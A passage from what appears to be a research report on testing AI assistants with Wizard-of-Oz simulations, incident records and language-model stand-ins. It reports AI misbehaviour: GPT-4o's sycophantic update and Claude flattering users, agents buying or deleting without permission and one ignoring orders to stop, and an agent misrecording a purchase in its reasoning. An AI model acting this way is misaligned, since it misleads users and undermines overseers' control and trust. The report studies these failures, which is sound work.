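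### An invented example of the uncertainty

Suppose 20 people test a simulated assistant that pays bills. Each receives ten answers, two of them wrong, and together they accept 14 of the 40 wrong answers. These numbers are invented. The overreliance rate is 14/40, or 35 percent, and its standard error is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.075.

The simple 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 20 to 50 percent.

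This calculation treats the 40 answers as if they came from 40 people, but someone who misses one wrong answer is more likely to miss the other. If the correlation between a person's two responses is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.3. The standard error rises to 0.086, and the interval widens to about 18 to 52 percent.

Adding participants would improve the estimate more than planting more errors per person. If the 20 participants each saw ten wrong answers, they would provide 200 responses, but the variance factor would be 3.7 and the margin of error about 13 points either way. If 100 participants each saw two wrong answers, they would also provide 200 responses, with a margin of about 7.5 points.

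Comparing two designs is harder still. If another 20 people tried a version with a warning and accepted 8 of 40 wrong answers, the rate would have fallen by 15 points. But the interval for that difference would run from a 37-point fall to a 7-point rise, so the team couldn't tell whether the warning had worked. The 33-point gap between COCCO and Hugo is better supported. Each participant there faced about eight contradictions, and assuming the same correlation of 0.3, the interval is roughly 16 to 49 points.

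### Rarer errors and longer use

In the invented test, one answer in five is wrong, but the finished assistant might be wrong only once in 200 answers. If people still accepted 35 percent of its errors, they would accept about two wrong answers per thousand, compared with 70 in the test.

The 35 percent probably wouldn't stay the same, though. A participant who catches one fraudulent bill will look harder at the next. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, considered deliberately showing errors to people who evaluate a program, to make them suspicious. When errors are rare, people have less reason to check and may accept a much larger share of them. If that share were 80 percent, Ruth would accept four wrong answers per thousand.

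A team can test for overreliance by giving one group frequent errors and another group a single error after thirty correct answers. The team has to plant the single error because a rare error may never occur on its own in a small study.

Months of use could change the rate further. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve one action after another stop paying attention, as Ruth did by her fortieth payment. They also draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of automated systems lose the skills they will need if the automation fails. Because their argument is based on other people's research, they don't estimate how quickly acceptance of errors would rise.

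Overreliance might also fall if people learn where an assistant is weak. Gu and colleagues thought that analysts might have adjusted their expectations if they had used the assistant for weeks. In a few comments, COCCO's users said they followed its advice less as the questions went on. A rate measured over one hour is therefore a poor guide to the rate after six months, and could be either too high or too low.

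### Checking a real agent's recorded work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a real agent. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and displays a log of its steps. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent tasks, then watched it or did other things while it worked.

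One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Participants also found the agent slow and wanted to leave it running while they worked on something else, so a slow wizard may be a realistic stand-in for such an agent.

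For the other two studies, the researchers replaced the live agent with recordings of its earlier runs. Participants imagined that they had requested the task and come back to find it finished. They saw the agent's answer, log and screenshots, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up because they wrote the summaries and highlights by hand, in place of software that would generate them. If the agent's log wrongly listed a requirement as met, the handmade summary did too.

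In the final study, 12 new participants each judged eight recorded answers, half of them wrong. They saw four in a version of the existing interface and four in a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published accuracy and confidence figures.

| | Existing interface | New interface |
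|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new interface helped people find errors faster but did not reduce overreliance, and people who accepted a wrong answer felt more confident in it. In the second study, participants often said they had made such mistakes because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. Gu's analysts also valued the explanations that came with suggestions, and one found an explanation convincing without being able to judge it. This similarity suggests that a wizard study can show why people overrely on an assistant, even if it can't predict how often. The two findings aren't independent, though, because Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin worked on both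 projects and both sets of participants were technically skilled.

Eleven of 24 is 46 percent, with a simple 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 66 percent. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, had about five minutes for each and could search the web, so people at home would probably check less. But the researchers chose tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, which made the errors harder to find than many everyday ones.

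Recordings solve several of the problems with using a wizard. The errors come from a real agent, so nobody has to invent them. Every participant sees the same errors, and the team can choose how many to include. But a recording can't answer follow-up questions or change course, so it works better for studying an agent that reports back when finished than an assistant that talks with its user throughout. Recording also requires an existing agent. A company that hasn't built its assistant could record a similar one, but would have to assume that its own will fail in similar ways.

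Experienced developers take similar shortcuts when they supervise real coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These observations don't provide an acceptance rate to compare with the one from the recordings.

### Incident reports

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They had three language models classify 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 by title and description, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three classified it that way. 147 incidents, or 11 percent, met this standard. The database covers AI of every kind, and the instructions excluded scams and other malicious uses.

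One of the researchers then classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 78. Allowing for chance, that is moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect). The published description of this check is also inconsistent, because half of the 100 incidents were supposed to be ones the models had labelled as overreliance, but the results include only 37. The 11 percent is therefore a rough figure, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

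Unlike most laboratory participants, people in real incidents have something to lose. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. But the 11 percent is a share of reported incidents, and nobody knows how many wrong outputs people received in the same period or how many they caught. Errors that people catch may never be reported, for example if Ruth spots the fraudulent bill and deletes it.

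## Records of released assistants and the harms small studies miss

Ibrahim and colleagues left malicious use out of their count of overreliance incidents. Wizard-of-Oz studies don't make up for this omission, because very few have recorded insults, deception or forbidden requests. Most of what they have recorded is closer to play, as when the students fooled around with Vero.

### A user who thought no person was there

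The clearest case of abuse comes from Chorus, an assistant that researchers opened to the public in 2016. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. People messaged Chorus through Google Hangouts. Workers hired through an online marketplace for small jobs proposed replies and voted on them, and Chorus sent a reply once enough workers supported it. In the first month, 59 volunteers held 320 conversations. The researchers didn't pay the volunteers or set them a task, and told them to use Chorus for "anything, anytime, anywhere".

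One volunteer sent sexual content, hate speech and threats of crimes over nearly three conversations. Judging by the message log, the volunteer at first thought Chorus was "a machine learning tech". After realising that people were answering, the volunteer apologised for disturbing them and was civil from then on.

Chorus wasn't a strict Wizard-of-Oz study, because workers sometimes told users who asked that a group of people was replying. But this user believed the assistant was a machine, as a Wizard-of-Oz study intends, and stopped the abuse after no longer believing it. That fits the finding by Gratch and colleagues that people are less guarded when they think no person is listening. This is only one user, though, who may have stopped out of shame or fear of the consequences. The user was also attacking the assistant itself, whereas Colin wants the home assistant's help against somebody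 else and might be polite while asking where Ruth has been.

Some of the hidden workers misbehaved too. One falsely told a user that Chorus needed to verify their real name, and another mocked a user's career prospects. A company that puts human workers behind its assistant has to plan for abuse by those workers as well as by users.

Huang and colleagues write that they ran into problems that had not come up in earlier laboratory studies of such systems. Chorus already had human operators in the laboratory, so the change of setting probably explains much of the difference.

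### Why paid participants rarely misbehave

Participants in a laboratory usually have a task to finish. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), programmers asked a simulated assistant for help with a software library, and over 90 percent of their messages were about the library. The researchers saw this as a strength of the method because they wanted realistic conversations about programming, but it would have left a team looking for misuse with less than a tenth of the messages to search.

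Participants also know they are being recorded, even if they don't know about the wizard. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) treats swearing at a computer as a penalty that people impose when no one is looking. According to the paper, people swear because the system does something odd and doesn't account for it, rather than because something has gone wrong. A wizard who apologises or explains would remove that reason to swear.

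A careful wizard makes few mistakes, which also removes one trigger for users' aggression. *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10 percent of users are aggressive toward conversational programs, for example by swearing at them when they make errors. In the first of two experiments, 175 people used programs that worked without errors, and the researchers saw no increase in aggression. They used programs that made errors in the second.

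Some Wizard-of-Oz experiments study abuse but don't measure how often it happens. In *This robot stinks!* (2017), a hidden operator controlled a robot or a computer that recorded people's answers, got some wrong and apologised. The researchers wanted to know how much sympathy onlookers feel for a machine after someone mistreats it.

A team can also ask participants to play the abuser. It might tell a participant to find out where Ruth was on Tuesday without letting her notice. The participant could discover that the assistant refuses to show "her" calendar but will show "our" calendar. One such success is enough to expose a gap in the rules. Participants also come up with excuses the designers hadn't thought of.

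Such an exercise can't show how many husbands would try, because the researchers supplied the motive. If every player fails, that is only weak evidence that a real husband would fail, because he knows his wife's habits and can keep trying for weeks, while a player has an hour and nothing at stake. When a wizard plays the assistant, the exercise tests only the written rules and the wizard's judgement, so a team has to repeat it once there is software to attack.

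### The chance of seeing a problem at least once

Even if people behaved in the laboratory exactly as they do at home, a small study would miss most rare problems. Suppose that a share p of users would show a certain problem during a session. The chance that one participant does not show it is 1 − p. If participants are independent of one another, the chance that none of n participants shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

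1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of users with the problem | Chance of seeing it among 20 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99.7% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2,995 |

Twenty participants are enough to find out that customers dislike a feature, but a study that small is very unlikely to include the one customer in a thousand who will use it to stalk somebody.

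The formula also gives an upper limit on how common a problem could be when a study finds no cases. If a problem affected 14 percent of users, a study of 20 people would still miss it one time in twenty. So a team that sees no cases among 20 participants can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that about one user in seven has the problem.

These figures depend on assumptions that often fail. Participants have to resemble future users. If controlling husbands never volunteer, a study won't include any, however many people it recruits. Participants also have to be independent, but members of a couple or team influence each other, so ten couples may provide little more evidence than ten individuals. The simulation has to create the situation in which the problem arises, and someone has to notice the problem. If observers miss half of the cases, the chance of spotting a problem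 that affects one person in four falls from 99.7 to 93 percent.

One of Chorus's 59 users was abusive, a rate of 1.7 percent. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.04 to 9 percent. If the true rate were 1.7 percent, a study of 20 similar people would have a 71 percent chance of including no abusive users.

### How common some harms are in real use

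Developers can search far more conversations than any laboratory can stage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis or of unusual attachment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

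Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods or hand over their moral judgement or personal decisions. A small language model first filtered out conversations irrelevant to these risks, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risk of distorted beliefs was rated severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information.

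| Sign | Rate | Out of | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a given week | 1.4% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a given week | 3.0% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a given week | 3.0% |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | Conversations | 1.5% |
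| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% | Conversations | 1.0% |
| Severely vulnerable user (Sharma and colleagues) | about 0.33% | Conversations | 6.5% |

The last column applies the formula to 20 users or 20 conversations. Its values are generous for OpenAI's figures because they assume that researchers observe each person for a week.

Rates differ greatly depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible heightened attachment, but only 0.03 percent of messages do. Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per person requires knowing how many conversations each person had. OpenAI's categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The categories describe the user's state, not a failure by ChatGPT, which may have responded well. Even a small percentage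 can mean many people, since Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, and 0.15 percent of that is more than 1.2 million.

Rare signs are hard to count accurately. If 150 of 100,000 users were planning suicide, a detector that finds 80 percent of them would flag 120. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would add about 100 people, and nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially. Sharma and colleagues checked their larger model against human ratings and found that over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "severe" would pass where a person had chosen "moderate".

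Neither source gives a rate of misuse. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent because they were studying harm to users. AI companies also publish reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports typically describe selected cases and omit the number of users or conversations the company searched, so readers cannot use the cases in the formula.

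The Claude conversations suggest that a small study could improve its chances by focusing on certain subjects. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 percent of those about software. At 8 percent, 20 conversations about relationships would have an 81 percent chance of including at least one such risk. A team looking for these risks will therefore learn more by asking participants to talk to the assistant about a quarrel they have had than by letting them ask about anything.

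However, the risk came largely from what Claude wrote. It distorted beliefs most often by flattering users and agreeing with them, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In some conversations it called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic". A wizard would probably soften such replies, so the 81 percent would apply only if the wizard were told to take the user's side. A team would give that instruction only if it already suspected that the software might take the user's side.

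Claude also wrote complete romantic messages for people, who appeared to send them unchanged. Some later regretted this and told Claude "it wasn't me". These users got the messages they had asked for, so an observer in a one-hour session would probably have recorded a success. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

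### Dependence that takes weeks to appear

The families who tried Nova showed signs of attachment within two weeks. Measuring whether attachment turns into dependence requires many more participants and a program that can talk to all of them.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and told them to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so wizards replacing ChatGPT would have had to provide about 87 hours of conversation every day.

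After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end of the study, people who had talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable than people who had started with the same scores but used it less.

Heavy use may not have caused the harm, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum, and someone going through a bad month might both talk more and feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

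The randomly assigned groups allow a better comparison. For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended up less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded with heavy use. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the voices changed how much people used the assistant. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed used it for 4.4. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the voice did by getting them to use the assistant for longer.

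In another trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 people who already used ChatGPT regularly to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for a single day. Software on their computers blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, but the effect was small, at a tenth of a standard deviation. People in that group also reported meeting more people in person. The longer break had no detectable effect on their mood or general well-being.

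About 84 percent of these users said they mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, so only a few had been looking for company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Similarly, if Ruth's home assistant answers every question she used to ask her sister, the sisters may talk less, even though no single answer in the log will look like a mistake.

The benefit was larger for people with older accounts, but the amount of daily use made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, a study that introduces people to a new assistant will miss the effect, however carefully the wizard plays the assistant. But the experiment did not randomize account age, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for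 a day or a fortnight, which could have affected their answers. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, though only 442 people responded at that point.

People drop out of long studies, and those who leave may be the ones who matter most. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being. They used a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the missing people that no one can fully check.

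*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, describes a longer trial that found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. For 21 days, its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. A team that knows only that its assistant is pleasant to talk to can't tell whether a longer trial would show harm or no overall effect.

### The flattering update of April 2025

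A product can also change after people have learned to trust it. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the subject, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

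OpenAI explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

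Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also talked to it, and some said that it felt "slightly off". They were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed flattery as a risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

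Anyone who relies on participants' ratings could make the same mistake. In feedback from Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Participants who rate a simulated assistant after an hour with it may prefer a wizard who agrees with them to one who tells them their plan is bad.

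A Wizard-of-Oz study could not have shown that this update would flatter people, because the flattery came from training, not from a script. But once the testers were suspicious, researchers could have given half of the participants frank replies and the other half flattering ones, then counted how many in each group went ahead with a foolish decision. If participants had rated the flattering version well but made worse decisions after using it, OpenAI would have had a reason to give its experts more weight than the user comparison.

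OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A simulation run in early 2024 with tasks realistic for that time would have included few such conversations. After the withdrawal, the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, add tests for flattery and, in some cases, let volunteers try new versions first.

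### Which incidents could a simulation have shown?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. Some happen while the agent is working, such as doing more than the user asked. Others happen after an error, such as ignoring an order to stop. The rest develop over time, such as dependence. Wang and colleagues didn't consider which incidents a simulation could have revealed, but their descriptions are detailed enough for a rough judgement.

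| Incident | Could a simulation have shown it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 | Yes | A wizard can buy without asking, and the participant can object |
| Meta's AI app put private conversations in a public feed | Yes | A mock-up can show whether people realise that they are publishing |
| A support agent for the coding tool Cursor invented a company rule | Partly | A planted false rule shows whether customers believe it, but not whether the software will invent one |
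| Customers talked a Claude agent that ran a vending business into giving away its stock | Partly | Customers might try the same on a wizard, who would be less likely to give in |
| Claude Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs | Partly | A simulation can show that users don't see what the agent is deleting, but not that it will pick the wrong folder |
| An OpenClaw agent went on deleting e-mails after repeated orders to stop | No | A wizard would have stopped |
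| A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds | No | The damage depended on the software's speed and its real access rights |
| Lovable's agent wrote faulty access controls that reached more than 170 applications | No | The fault was in generated code, and nobody noticed it before release |
| After months of using Autopilot, a Tesla driver held the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes before a fatal crash | No | The habit took months to form |

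In two of the collection's cases, a person died by suicide after talking with a companion chatbot, for six weeks in one case and ten months in the other. A laboratory session would have been far too short to reveal this danger, and no wizard could ethically have played the chatbot.

Simulation is best at finding failures that follow from how a company sets up an agent. Wang and colleagues argue that the quality of the model shapes failures less than what the agent may do without asking, what the user can see, and whether anyone can undo the result. Operator could buy the eggs only because it could spend money without asking. A team makes these choices before it has any software, so a wizard can act them out. The planners of Ruth's assistant could let a wizard pay for things without approval and find out in an afternoon that this makes people furious.

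An agent's speed is harder for a wizard to imitate. Wang and colleagues counted 60 incidents in which people could see something going wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely on its own. A slow wizard would have given those people time to step in.

A table like this one can easily overstate what simulation would have caught, because anyone who already knows about an incident can design a test for it. Before the egg incident, a team would have had to pick that request from thousands of others and then think of letting the wizard buy the eggs when the user had only asked for information. A list of real incidents also leaves out false alarms, the problems that a simulation would have predicted but that never happened.

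A fairer test would start before release. A team would run its simulation, write down which failures it expects and how often, and seal the list. Some time after the launch, people who had not seen the list would sort the real incidents before anyone compared them with the predictions. None of the projects described so far did this.

The databases miss harm that nobody reported, and they over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English. Slow harm makes a poor news story, which may be one reason why only 54 of the 695 incidents involve dependence. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against reading their counts as rates. Their search also missed relevant cases within the databases. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that it missed about 230 in all.

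An incident also has to happen before anyone can record it, and the photographs were gone by the time the case entered a database. Another company can use that case to write a scenario for its own assistant. For example, a wizard could tidy a participant's folders while researchers watch whether the participant checks what the wizard removes. If an assistant has no close predecessor, the team has only the scenarios it can think of itself.

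## Language models in place of the wizard or the user

A language model can make mistakes that nobody on the team would have thought of. If Ruth and Colin's assistant is going to run on a language model, a designer can write a page of instructions in the morning, have an existing model play the assistant, and watch people use it in the afternoon. A language-model wizard answers at once, doesn't tire and can talk to a thousand people at the same time, so it avoids several of the distortions that a slow, considerate human wizard introduces. However, its replies may reach participants before any researcher has read them.

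### GPT-4 as the wizard

In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for safely using a language model as the wizard. Their imaginary product was a chatbot that persuades people to buy electric cars. To avoid exposing anyone to offensive messages, they had the model talk to a copy of itself before testing it with people.

One copy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played the wizard, "Jamie". Another played a simulated user, "Leslie", whose age, income, ethnicity and politics mostly followed the US census. The researchers randomly varied whether Jamie admitted to being a bot, how much the two revealed about themselves, and whether Jamie had to chat about anything, stay on a topic or persuade. They also varied the "temperature", which controls how much the model's wording differs from one response to another. The two copies produced 131 conversations of 25 messages each,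 some about charities or home electrification instead of cars.

Software then scored the messages for toxicity, mood, repetition and readability. Jamie's toxicity averaged 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 counts as toxic, and the tone stayed cheerful whoever Leslie was supposed to be. But Jamie grew repetitive, with the similarity between consecutive messages rising from 0.53 in the first third of a conversation to 0.66 in the last. At the highest temperature, the text became very hard to read. The software did not detect that in one conversation the two copies swapped roles and Jamie started explaining why it couldn't afford a car.

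In the repair step that follows, a team might rewrite the instructions or retrain the model. Fang and colleagues instead kept the settings that had worked best. They then recruited 56 people who had a driving licence but no electric car, and each talked to Jamie for 12 turns. The participants rated the conversation 4.4 out of 5 on average, and Jamie repeated itself less with them than it had with Leslie.

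Two specialists read 25 conversations from each stage and found new problems in those with human participants. Jamie was "politely pushy" with participants who clearly didn't want an electric car, assumed they could charge one at home overnight, and showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford one. These are small value conflicts between a seller's aim and a buyer's budget. A human wizard would probably have backed off, so the model was more useful for exposing these conflicts.

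The toxicity scores offer limited reassurance. Even if the 131 simulated conversations were independent, finding no toxic ones would rule out only a toxicity rate above about 2 percent, and the scores don't measure the quality of financial advice. The study also had no human wizard, so it can't show whether people treat a human wizard differently from a language model.

The study was also unusual in telling participants only that they would talk to "Jamie". Jamie was a bot and hid this, though many participants guessed it from the typing speed. A team studying misuse should tell participants that a machine is answering, since people are less guarded when they think no person is listening. With a language-model wizard, that statement is also true, which removes much of the deception that Fraser and Gilbert objected to.

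GPT-4's particular faults matter less now that newer models have replaced it. These newer models can also follow several people at once, which Nova's researchers had to do themselves. Recent studies of newer models have mostly tested them as the user, which was Leslie's role.

### Scarecrows and whether anyone replaces them

In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) give the language model a smaller role, in which it temporarily fills a gap in a robot's software, as a partial wizard does. They call a model used this way a Scarecrow, after the character in Baum's novel who lacks a brain.

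Williams and colleagues' main example is DIARC, a software framework for robots. A student who wants to study a robot's moral reasoning must first write grammar rules that turn sentences into logical formulas. The paper shows prompts that get ChatGPT to convert sample sentences correctly, so the student can start on the moral reasoning sooner. A robot can contain several Scarecrows at once, which would be impractical with several wizards.

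The risk depends on which missing part of the system the model fills in for. A Scarecrow that writes the robot's replies has far more opportunity to insult someone than one that turns orders into formulas. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the exact model, version and prompts, why they used a model, and how they dealt with the ethical risks. They also want researchers to say whether the model is a stand-in and, if so, what it would take to replace it.

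The obvious objection to using a language model as a temporary wizard, or Scarecrow, is that nobody will replace it. Thill complains that wizards in robot research no longer get replaced, but makes an exception for Scarecrows because replacement is their stated purpose. That seems generous, because a company can put a Scarecrow that works well enough straight into the product, whereas it has to replace a human wizard, who draws a salary and works limited hours, before it can sell anything.

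In *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025), some of whom had earlier proposed Scarecrows, note that language models don't stay in the laboratory as wizards do. They write that researchers typically use the models, or plan to, on robots out in the world. They don't report how many Scarecrows have been replaced. They conclude that researchers owe information to engineers, users, buyers, lawyers and regulators as well as to each other. They leave bystanders off this list, though they grant that bystanders may have privacy concerns. Ruth's sister is in much the same position, since the assistant reads her messages although she never chose to use it.

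Keeping the model can be reasonable. Williams and colleagues wouldn't call it a Scarecrow if it were the best available solution and met the researchers' needs. Keeping it becomes a problem when the team picked it because it was good enough for one experiment. Suppose the team is testing the wording of fraud warnings and lets a Scarecrow decide which of Ruth's bills are genuine. The team learns which wording people prefer, but not how often the Scarecrow is wrong. If the Scarecrow then stays in the product, Ruth is relying on a component that nobody tested.

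### Working agents on a real website

Apple's researchers have tried both a human wizard and working software. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) again reports the simulation with holiday rentals and warranties, and adds AgentUXLab, a tool that lets designers who aren't writing code build an agent that operates websites.

The designer draws a flow chart. Its boxes stand for the agent's actions, such as showing a plan, clicking on the page or asking for confirmation, and its lines are labelled with conditions, such as "risk". The tool turns the chart into written instructions for a language model. The agent then works in a real browser beside a chat panel, where the designer can pause it, cancel it or read its reasoning.

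Fourteen employees of one company each had 30 minutes to design an agent for a popular coffee chain's website. The researchers had logged in to a real account with payment details. One designer had switched off the preview of the agent's clicks and didn't notice it adding four croissants to the cart. Another expected one item at the checkout and found four. A third watched the agent enter the account password without asking and called this "definitely not the most comfortable thing". When a designer ordered a large latte, the agent added a medium one but recorded it as large in its reasoning.

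In the wizard study, researchers chose the errors in advance. A researcher moving the cursor was unlikely to buy four croissants by accident, and even less likely to give a false account of the purchase afterwards. The latte error is more worrying for overreliance, because a user who checks the agent's explanation instead of the cart will not notice it.

Half of the designers lost track of whether the agent was running, stuck or waiting for them, and half had to pause it to keep up. They were testing the agent, so customers at home might miss even more. But the designers were also learning an unfamiliar tool under time pressure, which customers wouldn't be. Liang and colleagues don't count errors per run, so the study gives no error rate for comparison.

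Trying the agent also changed people's minds. One designer made it report everything and then found that it produced "way too much text". Another had it ask the user lots of questions and later decided this was too much work. Participants in the wizard study had also wanted to approve risky steps without having to watch the agent. A designer with a working agent can run into that contradiction and try another design within the half hour.

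Finding the cause of a fault was harder. Several designers saw menus with too few choices, but only one worked out that the cause was the tool's instructions and the agent's partial view of the page. A team can ask a human wizard what went wrong, but the designers in the AgentUXLab study mostly relied on the agent's stated reasoning, which was sometimes false.

### Simulated customers

Software can take the participant's place as well. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for things like a monitor or an outfit for a summer wedding. Each person first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, routines and shopping habits. The researchers used the answers to make a "digital twin" of each person, played by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which repeated the tasks on the real website.

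| | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Total length of messages (characters) | 120 | 218 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 3.97 |

The twins matched their owners' decisions on whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, but according to the paper all the people bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored at least as high. Person and twin picked the same product in only 1.3 percent of cases, and their action sequences had a similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

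People and their twins didn't differ significantly in how they rated trust and helpfulness, but they commented on different things. One person was frustrated that Rufus got her gender wrong and showed her men's clothes. Others missed being able to see many products at once, or warned about manipulation. The twins rarely reported any frustration and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organised. A company that read only the twins' comments would have missed the value conflicts.

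In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found similar shortcomings when they compared 30 people with GPT-4o simulations in a test of software that learns how someone likes to write. The model's writing and judgements showed hints of bias and a lack of depth. The people seemed biased too, and Gröner and Chiou decline to draw a general conclusion about simulated participants from the differences.

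### How far simulated users are from real ones

The largest of these comparisons uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which one language model plays the agent and another plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 different simulated users. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 throughout.

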